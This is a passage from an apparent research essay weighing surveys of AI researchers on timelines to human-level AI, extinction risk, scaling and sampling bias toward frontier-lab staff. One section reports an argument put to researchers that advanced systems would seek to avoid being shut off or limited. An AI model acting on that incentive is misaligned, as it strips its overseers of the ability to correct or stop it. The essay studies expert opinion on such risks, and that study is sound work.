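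They approached people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012, belonged to the Greek association for AI, or were among the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI by | 90% chance of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance that HLMI's impact is "extremely bad" |
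|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy-of-AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |

The last column gives means, and the other estimates are medians. "Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

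The survey can't show whether AGI conference attendees and the most cited authors really had different timelines. The attendees' median date for HLMI was ten years earlier, but the mean years were 2073 for the attendees and 2072 for the most cited authors. A few people gave dates centuries away, which pulled the means up and made them so imprecise that the standard error of the difference between them is about 27 years.

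The groups differed more on expected harm. People from the two kinds of conference put the chance of existential catastrophe at roughly 20%, about three times as high as the other two groups did. The two more worried groups clearly shared an interest in the nature or future of AI as a whole, rather than in a particular engineering problem. Müller and Bostrom call them "theoretical" and the other two "technical", but these labels don't fit, because they also write that the vast majority of the AGI attendees did technical work.

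They had also attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and knew who was asking. The invitation to the most cited authors said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. People who took his concerns seriously were presumably more willing to help than people who thought the subject was nonsense. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to see whether they held different views, but only three responded, which is too few to tell.

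The mix of groups also affects the survey's most quoted result, that experts see about a one-in-three chance of HLMI turning out "bad" or "extremely bad". AGI conference attendees supplied 42% of the replies. The most cited authors gave the two outcomes a combined probability of 21%, and the Greek researchers gave them 19%.

Müller and Bostrom tested something close to subfield. They asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and let them choose several. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and their predictions.

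This is weak evidence that subfield doesn't matter, because experts may favour approaches they don't work on, and someone who chose six approaches can't be assigned to any one camp. The field has also changed greatly since then. Most of these experts left neural networks off their lists, but nearly every frontier-lab researcher now works on them.

### Natural language processing in 2022

Natural language processing (NLP) is the subfield that language models have changed most, and the only one with a large survey of its own. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, asking them to agree or disagree with 32 statements. It targeted people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. By the paper's count, 6,323 people qualified, and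 327 of them (5%) completed the survey. About 73% of respondents worked in academia and 22% in industry. Many had found the survey through Twitter, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. About 73% found it plausible that automation would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

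This result doesn't show whether NLP researchers were more or less worried than other AI researchers. ESPAI's 2022 round, which began that June, is ideally timed for a comparison, and 48% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to HLMI having an extremely bad long-run impact. But the NLP survey asked whether a catastrophe was "plausible" rather than how likely it was, and two people who both put the chance at 2% could easily disagree about whether that makes it plausible. ESPAI's question also assumed HLMI would be built and mentioned human extinction, which a nuclear war might not cause. Some NLP respondents complained that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison, and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

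The survey is more useful for showing which opinions go together. Of the people who thought AGI was an important concern, 74% believed that recent research was moving towards it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Answers to all four statements about AGI and major risks were positively correlated. Still, 23% of respondents thought AI could transform society but didn't think AGI should be a priority. Even among people who expected NLP to have a good effect on the world overall, 32% found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the rest.

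Academics and people in industry differed clearly on two questions. About 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Academics were also more likely to favour borrowing ideas from neighbouring sciences (85% compared with 68%). Michael and colleagues don't mention any split between academia and industry on AGI or catastrophe.

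Their list of the ten strongest correlations between people's backgrounds and their opinions puts a limit on how large such a split could be. The weakest correlation on the list is 0.19, so working in industry can't have had a stronger correlation than that with the answers about catastrophe. This sounds tiny, but it leaves room for a substantial gap. Suppose a fraction $p$ of respondents work in industry and a fraction $q$ of everyone agrees with a statement. If each answer is simply yes or no, a correlation of $r$ means that the two groups' rates of agreement differ by

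$$d = r\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}} = 0.19 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{0.22 \times 0.78}} \approx 0.22.$$

Industry and academia could therefore have differed by about 20 percentage points on catastrophe without making the list.

The same list includes gender, location, employer and membership of an under-represented minority, but no specialty within NLP. Women (46%) and people from under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely than others to find a catastrophe plausible. However, the largest correlation between any background characteristic and any opinion was only 0.25 in size. Opinions were better predictors of one another. For example, the belief that a model trained only on text could understand language had a correlation of 0.42 with the belief that recent progress was leading towards AGI.

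### Conferences and research areas in ESPAI

ESPAI covers many subfields. In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed only people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two best-known machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, some of which cover AI more broadly. Grace and colleagues report that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 round had very similar opinions to the full sample, but they made up 58% of it, which limited how much the two could differ.

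It's more informative to compare the two original conferences with the four venues that AI Impacts added. The two groups of researchers gave dates for an even chance of HLMI that were about three months apart. For nearly all the narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, the difference was well under a year. The largest gap, for full automation of labour, was about six years, which is small for an event that respondents expected to be 93 years away. These figures cover only dates, so they don't show whether the two groups agreed about extinction.

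But these conferences all publish papers on many topics, so comparing them can hide big disagreements between subfields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computer vision researchers expected HLMI in 2040 and planning researchers expected it in 2060. If vision researchers made up half of one conference's authors and 40% of another's, and planning researchers made up the rest, the two conferences' average dates would differ by only two years. ESPAI also didn't recruit through the specialist conferences for computer vision, robotics or NLP, where people who rarely publish general machine learning papers are easiest to find.

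ESPAI does ask respondents about their own area. Each person named the area in which they had worked longest and how long they had worked there. They then estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked for $t$ years and the area has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance, then at a constant pace the time left is

$$\frac{t}{f} - t = \frac{t(1-f)}{f}.$$

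Suppose a researcher had worked on speech recognition for five years and thought the field had covered a fifth of the distance to human-level performance in that time. At the same pace, the rest would take 20 years. The median projection of this kind in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 years when AI Impacts asked researchers directly how long it would take to reach an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

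The 19-year projection is probably too long, even on the respondents' own assumptions. About 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half, so assuming a constant pace understates how fast progress had recently been. The formula in the appendix by Grace and colleagues, $t/f$, also includes the years a person has already worked. If they used it as printed, the projections overstate the time left by several more years, since the median respondent had worked in the area for five.

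The similarity between 19 and 24 years suggests that most respondents didn't see their own subfield as unusually far behind. If they had, their projections for it would have been well after HLMI. But a median doesn't show how roboticists compared with language researchers. Some people also named a method, such as reinforcement learning, as their area instead of a task, such as speech recognition, and HLMI could arrive through one very successful method while most others are still far from human level.

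Respondents seem to think that jobs like their own are hard to automate. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). Perhaps they know the difficulties of their own work best, and surgeons would have said the same about surgery.

AI Impacts asked respondents for their research area, but Grace and colleagues don't break down the results by it. They compare respondents by venue, employer, region, gender, seniority and how much they had thought about the subject. The Effective Altruism Forum post on the 2022 round did compare specialties, but only 149 people answered the general extinction question. If they were split evenly among ten specialties, each would have about 15 people. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as earlier, the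 difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 18 points.

The 2023 round could allow a much more precise comparison. If all 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question had also named their area, ten equal specialties would have about 130 people each, and the margin of error would shrink to about six points. That would be enough to detect a large difference between, say, computer vision and reinforcement learning.

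### Whether scaling is enough

The disagreement most closely tied to specialty is over whether larger versions of today's systems would be enough for AGI. The best-known survey on this question is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which convened 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 to assess the state of the field. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as TechSpot and others reported.

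Probably few of these respondents work on scaling. About 67% listed academia as their main affiliation and 19% listed corporate research, and roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. More than half were from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. These figures don't identify the people who train very large models. Such people were probably rare among the academics, and "corporate research" covers far more than the frontier labs.

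Although 76% of respondents called success unlikely, every scaling specialist could have disagreed. About 90 respondents worked in corporate research, and about 114 didn't call success unlikely, so all the corporate researchers could have been among those 114. That probably isn't what happened, but it shows that the total is weak evidence of what any minority of respondents thinks.

Other surveys suggest that doubts about scaling are widespread outside the labs. In the NLP survey, only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, even with all the data and computing power that might exist this century. Respondents had expected about 47% of their colleagues to agree, the largest misjudgement in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling had given a false impression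 of what researchers thought. In Field's 2025 survey, too, only a minority believed in existing methods, whereas most of the frontier-lab researchers interviewed later expected steady improvement to be enough to automate AI research.

Researchers who doubt scaling don't necessarily expect long timelines. They might think that AGI needs a new idea and expect someone to have it by 2035. They may also still think AI is dangerous. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist that he objected to the vast investments in scaling, but he has also argued that highly advanced AI could be dangerous, and ESPAI uses that argument in its questions. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% of the AAAI respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

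AI systems have improved greatly on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning since the AAAI survey. Anyone who thought in early 2025 that the technology was about to stall was wrong. Some of the 76% may have changed their minds, so the figure is not a reliable measure of current opinion.

The higher scores don't settle whether scaling alone leads to AGI. Besides making their systems larger, companies changed how they train models, let them reason for longer before answering, and gave them better tools. A sceptic can count these changes as the new ideas she said were necessary, while a scaling specialist can call them ordinary refinements of the current approach. An earlier result that Grace and colleagues mention is also ambiguous. In April 2024 an annual review of AI progress reported that AI still trailed people at competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof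 won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Either side could claim this as support, because AlphaProof combined a language model with reinforcement learning and software that checks formal proofs.

A high test score also isn't the same as AGI. Tests mostly consist of well-defined problems with checkable answers, but a job usually includes deciding which problem to work on. A fairer test of scaling would keep the method fixed, add only computing power and data, and see whether the system could do new kinds of work.

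### Separating subfield from employer and prior thought

Even a clear difference between subfields might have another cause, such as how much researchers have thought about advanced AI. The AGI conference attendees in the 2012–13 survey had almost certainly thought more about it than the typical member of the Greek association. In ESPAI, people who have thought more about the subject tend to give higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, so prior thought could account for much of the difference in expected harm between the two groups. An effect of employer could also be mistaken for an effect of subfield if language researchers are more likely than planning researchers to work for a frontier lab.

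Separating these influences requires comparing people who differ in specialty but have the same kind of employer and have thought about the subject a similar amount. Splitting the 1,321 answers from 2023 by ten specialties, two kinds of employer and two levels of prior thought would leave about 33 people in each group, with a margin of error of about 12 points when comparing any two groups. A statistical model that uses all the answers could be more precise, but only by assuming that specialty has much the same effect in companies as in universities. That assumption is doubtful for views on scaling, because a language researcher at a frontier lab may train the largest models, while one at a university studies models that others trained.

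For conventional subfields such as vision, robotics and planning, it is unclear from the published data whether specialty predicts views on catastrophe. There is slightly better evidence that specialty makes little difference to timelines, because researchers who published at different conferences gave almost identical dates and most didn't expect their own area to lag far behind the rest of AI.

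Scaling specialists are more likely to be a real exception. The frontier-lab interviews suggest this, as does the link in the NLP survey between faith in language models and belief in progress towards AGI. But none of these surveys recorded who had trained a very large model. People who already believed in scaling had a good reason to go into that work, so even a large gap in a survey wouldn't show that the work had changed anyone's mind.

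## Whether conference-based surveys reach frontier-lab staff

Conference-based surveys probably reach some frontier-lab staff, but too few to show what they think as a group. ESPAI invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, and many of those who train the largest models rarely publish there. Even those who do may be missing from the results, because AI Impacts can't find a working address for them or they ignore the invitation.

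### From authors to answers

The sampling frame for ESPAI's 2024 round, meaning the list from which it drew the people it invited, consisted of people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

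The 2024 survey received 1,580 responses to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 8%. That figure is too low because some invitations were sent to the wrong people. If mistaken invitations were as common among people who didn't reply as among those who did, about 15,300 invitations went to the right people, and about 10% of those people answered. This is still lower than the rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The 2023 round was also much larger than the 2024 round, although AI Impacts, which ran both, describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

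Grace and colleagues give enough detail about the 2023 round to follow it stage by stage.

| Stage (2023) | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from papers | about 21,800 | – |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

### Where frontier staff drop out

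The AI Impacts survey probably loses more frontier-lab staff when it selects whom to invite than at any later stage. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think researchers at frontier companies are under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The invitation list is drawn from a single year's papers, so a researcher who spends that year on secret pretraining work gets no invitation, however much she published before.

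The sampling frame also depends on where people published, regardless of their current job. A PhD student who had a paper at NeurIPS in 2023 and joined OpenAI in 2024 could have received an invitation that December. The frontier-lab staff who get invitations are therefore probably disproportionately recent arrivals from universities and people working on subjects that their employers are willing to publish.

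Conference-based surveys can also fail to reach researchers who have changed jobs. AI Impacts looks for email addresses in researchers' papers and elsewhere, but a university may close an account when its owner leaves for a company. In 2023, AI Impacts found no address for 8% of the names, and 8% of the addresses it did find failed.

Researchers in industry were also less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up their employers and other details. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Since 15% of everyone with a working address responded, the odds that an industry researcher responded were about

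$$0.61 \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.108,$$

which is a response rate of just under 10%. As before, "industry" means any company, and frontier-lab staff may be busier or more secretive than other company researchers.

An invented example shows how these losses add up. Suppose the frontier labs employ 4,000 researchers, and one in ten of them published at the six venues in the relevant year. At the 2023 rates for finding addresses, working addresses and industry responses, the number who take the survey is

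$$4{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.92 \times 0.92 \times 0.097 \approx 33.$$

Only about half of the respondents would get the general extinction question, which leaves 16 answers from 4,000 people. In this example, 3,600 people are excluded because they didn't publish, and sending more reminders wouldn't change that. If half of the 4,000 had published, about 78 would have answered the extinction question.

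### Efforts to get a fair sample

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to limit it by saying little about the survey in advance. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

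In 2022, Grace sent survey invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit. With each combination, 8–9% of people responded before the reminders went out. She changed other parts of the invitation too, so this wasn't a careful experiment, but she thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI logo had attracted many more people.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Fifty dollars for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes is presumably more attractive to a PhD student than to a frontier-lab employee, so the payment may have raised the overall response rate without attracting many of the most underrepresented people. Grace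 suggests offering some people much more than $50 to see how the results change.

The comparison with non-respondents also showed that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Women made up only about a tenth of either group, so their lower response rate can't have changed the overall results much. Correcting for region would probably make the results slightly more alarming, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median probability of an extinction-level outcome.

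AI Impacts could correct for the shortage of industry respondents by counting each industry answer about 1.6 times. This would make little difference to the median for extinction risk, which was the same for industry and academic respondents. It also wouldn't show what frontier-lab staff think, because they are probably a small part of the industry group.

### Whether worried people answer more often

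Critics of ESPAI suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take the survey, which would inflate its estimates of extinction risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises nearly the opposite concern, that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, since people who think AI will be very powerful may have both high hopes and serious fears. In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

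Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond. They often know about the survey, and a handful have written to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. She also knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One concern was that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems".

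The bias wouldn't need to be enormous to matter. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run impact would be extremely bad. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of everyone invited would answer this way, and that these people are $k$ times as likely as the others to take the survey. Then

$$\frac{0.58}{0.42} = k \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If people who would answer 5% or more were more than about 40% likelier to respond than others, they would make up less than half of everyone invited, and the true median would be below 5%. A difference of this size is quite possible, since the gap in response rates between industry researchers and everyone else was larger. But someone's employer is visible before they open the survey, while their opinion can affect whether they respond only if they guess what the survey is about.

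AI Impacts' best reply to the objection that its survey attracted people worried about AI risk comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Among those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are worried about it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", so committed safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample.

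This is strong evidence that an influx of safety researchers didn't produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence that sceptics weren't skipping the survey, because someone who finds talk of extinction silly may have thought very little about it. If many such people recognised the survey and deleted the email, even the respondents who had thought little about extinction would be more worried than the researchers they are meant to represent. The vague invitation makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

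The reply also provides almost no evidence about frontier labs. Their staff have probably thought about advanced AI more than most researchers have, so few of them would belong to the group that had thought about it "a little" or less. That group's answers therefore can't show whether the frontier-lab staff who took part in ESPAI were typical of their colleagues.

### People who start but don't finish

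Few people can have quit the 2023 survey in disapproval of its questions about extinction, because 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey, and on average 96% of people who saw a question answered it. The most-skipped question, which 90% answered, was about when AI researchers' own jobs could be automated. This kind of dropout is harder to rule out for the 2022 round, which only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished.

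A further 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. AI Impacts thinks they had little effect on the results, because they could see only three pages of questions and only the third mentioned extinction. In the worst case, all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. The share answering 5% or more would then fall from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Some of the 492 were surely just busy, so the real effect must have been smaller, but the margin for treating 5% as a firm minimum is still narrow.

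### Other expert samples

The 2024 UCL survey had a 4% response rate, according to AI Impacts. With 4,260 respondents, that implies around 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts also criticizes the UCL team for reporting no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and for apparently discarding 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, so its criticisms aren't neutral, but it is clearly more transparent about its own methods.

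A low response rate isn't the same as a biased result. If a fraction $r$ of the people invited respond, the error in the sample's average is

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N),$$

where $\bar{y}_R$ is the average among respondents and $\bar{y}_N$ is the average that non-respondents would have given. Going from a response rate of 15% to one of 4% increases the first factor only from 0.85 to 0.96. The difference between the two groups matters far more, and the response rate doesn't reveal it. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. By that standard ESPAI does fairly well, but so could a survey with badly skewed results.

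Panels of selected experts don't depend on conference papers, but they may not include many frontier-lab staff either. This seems true of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Nine of its 272 participants, or about 3%, reportedly worked at frontier companies. Participants were asked, among other things, how responsible different actors are for dealing with AI risks, based on each actor's obligation, capability and influence in causing harm. These actors included developers of general-purpose AI, so very few of the people assessing frontier companies' responsibilities worked for one.

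That study's risk estimate isn't comparable with ESPAI's. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if there were no further safeguards. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

Several older samples that Grace and colleagues mention either would have reached even fewer frontier-lab staff than ESPAI or share its weakness. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues invited 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, of whom 524 took part. The Generation Lab's 2023 survey covered 216 computer science professors. In 2022, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 88 superforecasters but only 59 specialists across AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, so the group of AI specialists can't have been large.

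Playtech reports that the Cybernews poll of October 2026 accepted people who had contributed to preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. A frontier lab that no longer sends much work to conferences may still post preprints, so a large survey that included preprint contributors might reach more of the lab's staff than a conference-based one. The Cybernews poll had only 103 respondents, too few to show much about frontier-lab staff.

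The choice of participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, can affect the results in two ways. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that one question asked members to predict what the panel would say in 2030. On average, they thought 23% of members would say that AI had come closest to the "rapid" progress scenario. Adding a hundred frontier-lab employees would change both who makes the prediction and whose opinions are predicted. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI labs do. But the heads may not speak for their staff, so this comparison isn't a substitute for surveying the staff.

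A survey should be able to reach large numbers of frontier staff. *Pacing the Frontier* has collected signatures from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, almost as many people as AI Impacts analysed in its 2024 round. Signing isn't the same as answering a survey, and some of the signatories may not be researchers, but a survey could probably get a decent sample by sampling from the companies' staff instead of from lists of authors. The hard part would be getting the companies to share staff lists, or finding another way to invite people who wouldn't have volunteered.

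### How much missing staff would change the results

ESPAI's average would probably change very little if it reached more frontier staff. Suppose academics put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 15% on average and frontier staff put it at 25%. (These numbers are invented too, and the example leaves out everyone else.) If frontier staff are a fraction $s$ of the sample, the overall average is

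$$15(1-s) + 25s = 15 + 10s.$$

If frontier-lab staff put the risk at 25% on average and other respondents put it at 15%, increasing frontier staff from 2% to 10% of the sample would raise the overall average from 15.2% to 16%. Even if frontier staff put the risk at 65%, the same change would raise the average only from 16% to 20%.

Having so few frontier staff in the sample makes it much harder to find out what they think. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general extinction question. If 2% of them were frontier staff, that would be 26 people. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as in earlier examples, their average would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If they really averaged 25%, the survey could easily produce an estimate of 17% or 33%, so it might miss the difference from academics. With 10% frontier staff, or 132 people, the margin would be about four points.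 Giving frontier staff extra weight would require the larger sample, because weighting a very imprecise estimate more heavily mostly adds noise.

The median could change more, because 47% of the 1,321 answers were already 10% or higher. Suppose that frontier staff were 2% of the sample and that 90% of them gave at least 10%. Then about 46% of everyone else must have done so. If frontier staff had been 10% of the sample instead, the overall share would have been

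$$0.9 \times 46.1 + 0.1 \times 90 \approx 50.5\%,$$

and the published median would have been 10% instead of 5%, without a single person changing their mind.

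## Whether knowing more about the arguments changes researchers' views

Frontier-lab staff know more than most researchers about what the newest AI systems can do, and safety researchers know more about the arguments that such systems could be dangerous. If either kind of knowledge changes people's minds, it could explain some of the differences between groups, and it might be a reason to side with the better informed.

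Researchers' timelines shortened after much better systems became public in 2022 and 2023, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe barely changed. Researchers who have thought more about advanced AI are somewhat more worried about it, though the link is probably much weaker than ESPAI's published figures suggest. Hearing the arguments appears to affect newcomers more than people who have already taken a side.

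### What better systems changed

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic launched competitors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that one strength of repeated surveys is that they can show how experts respond to events like these. Grace and colleagues report the following changes.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
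|---|---|---|
| Year with an even chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Mean chance that AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean chance that inability to control AI causes one | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Mean chance that HLMI's long-run impact is "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |

While the HLMI date moved 13 years, the medians on both extinction questions stayed the same, and people became less likely to expect an extremely bad impact from HLMI. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, however, so the standard error of the change in its mean is

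$$\sqrt{\frac{22.1^2}{149} + \frac{23^2}{1321}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

A true rise of about four points could therefore have gone unnoticed, but not one of ten.

This wasn't a clean test of whether exposure to AI systems changes researchers' views. Different people answered each year, and during the same months researchers heard far more about the risks because of two widely publicised open letters and the first serious talk of regulation. The two influences may have cancelled out if, for example, researchers found ChatGPT reassuringly obedient but the open letters alarming.

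Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Seeing better chatbots seems to have changed researchers' forecasts for particular tasks less than their general sense of how far away human-level AI was.

Frontier-lab staff see new systems first and use them more than others do, so this pattern suggests they would have shorter timelines but not necessarily be more worried. Shlegeris heard from lab employees that inside information had changed only some people's views of the risk, which loosely fits this expectation.

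### People who have thought more

ESPAI asks people how much they have thought about what machines smarter than humans would do to society. In 2023, 1,113 people said "a lot" or "a great deal", and 621 said "a little" or "very little". The median answer to the extinction question was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less.

Grace and colleagues report a larger difference in their appendix. Among those who had thought more, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. For an extremely good outcome, the shares were 41% and 68%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that researchers who have thought more about advanced AI are much less hopeful and much more fearful about it.

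These figures can't be right. The same appendix puts the median probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% among people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The totals are also implausible. Of all 2,704 respondents, about 1,030 gave at least 10%, and the two groups would account for about 1,000 of them. Only roughly 30 of the other 970 respondents, or 3%, would then have given at least 10%, even though most of them had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount.

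The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two figures for the people who had thought more, and wrote "greater than 10%" where the calculation used "at least 10%".

| Gave at least a 10% chance to | Had thought less | Had thought more (probable) | Had thought more (as published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely good outcome | 68% | 71% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome | 34% | 41% | 71% |

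This correction removes the contradiction in the published version. The medians become possible, and the share of the remaining respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance is 37%, between the other two groups. Only the raw data could confirm the correction.

The gap between people who had thought more and people who had thought less then shrinks from 37 points to seven. Seven points is still about three standard errors, so the link between thought and worry is probably real, though modest. People who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15% versus 10%), so they seem to expect AI to matter more, whether its effects are good or bad.

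*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found a similar pattern in the 2022 data, with more concern among respondents who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or its effects on society. Field reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts.

None of this measures how well anyone has thought about AI risk, since a person could worry about AI for years without reading a serious objection. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who doubts that most people answering such surveys "are performing a careful risk analysis".

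### Putting the arguments to researchers

A better test is to present the arguments to researchers and see whether their views change. Vael Gates did this in February and March 2022, in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, so most hadn't sought out the subject.

Gates presented two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals. The researchers said whether they found each argument valid and discussed why.

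Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Half the researchers reported a lasting effect from an hour's conversation, but the follow-up question was yes-or-no, so someone who had become more confident that the arguments were wrong could also have answered yes. There was no comparison group, and people may have wanted to be kind to an interviewer they had liked. Researchers who said during the interview that they had changed their minds about something were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), which is evidence against politeness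 being the only explanation.

Gates also looked for what predicted a lasting effect, but neither researchers' timelines nor their sympathy for the arguments did. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic. Newcomers were perhaps more likely to change, but there was too little data to be sure. Thinking that AGI would happen at all was close to a precondition for worrying about it. Some timelines changed during the conversations. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never come, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. In the four of these cases that the analysts checked, the person gave the estimate after saying "never".

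*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the views of a self-selected public audience changed at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered the same questions before and afterwards, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

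| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Unlike Gates's follow-up, this design shows which way people's views changed. It also shows that familiarity and worry were unrelated in this audience before the event, presumably because nearly everyone who came was already worried. But the second survey came right after the talk, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The "experts" rated their own expertise, and only two of them changed their views. The results are very weak evidence about machine learning researchers.

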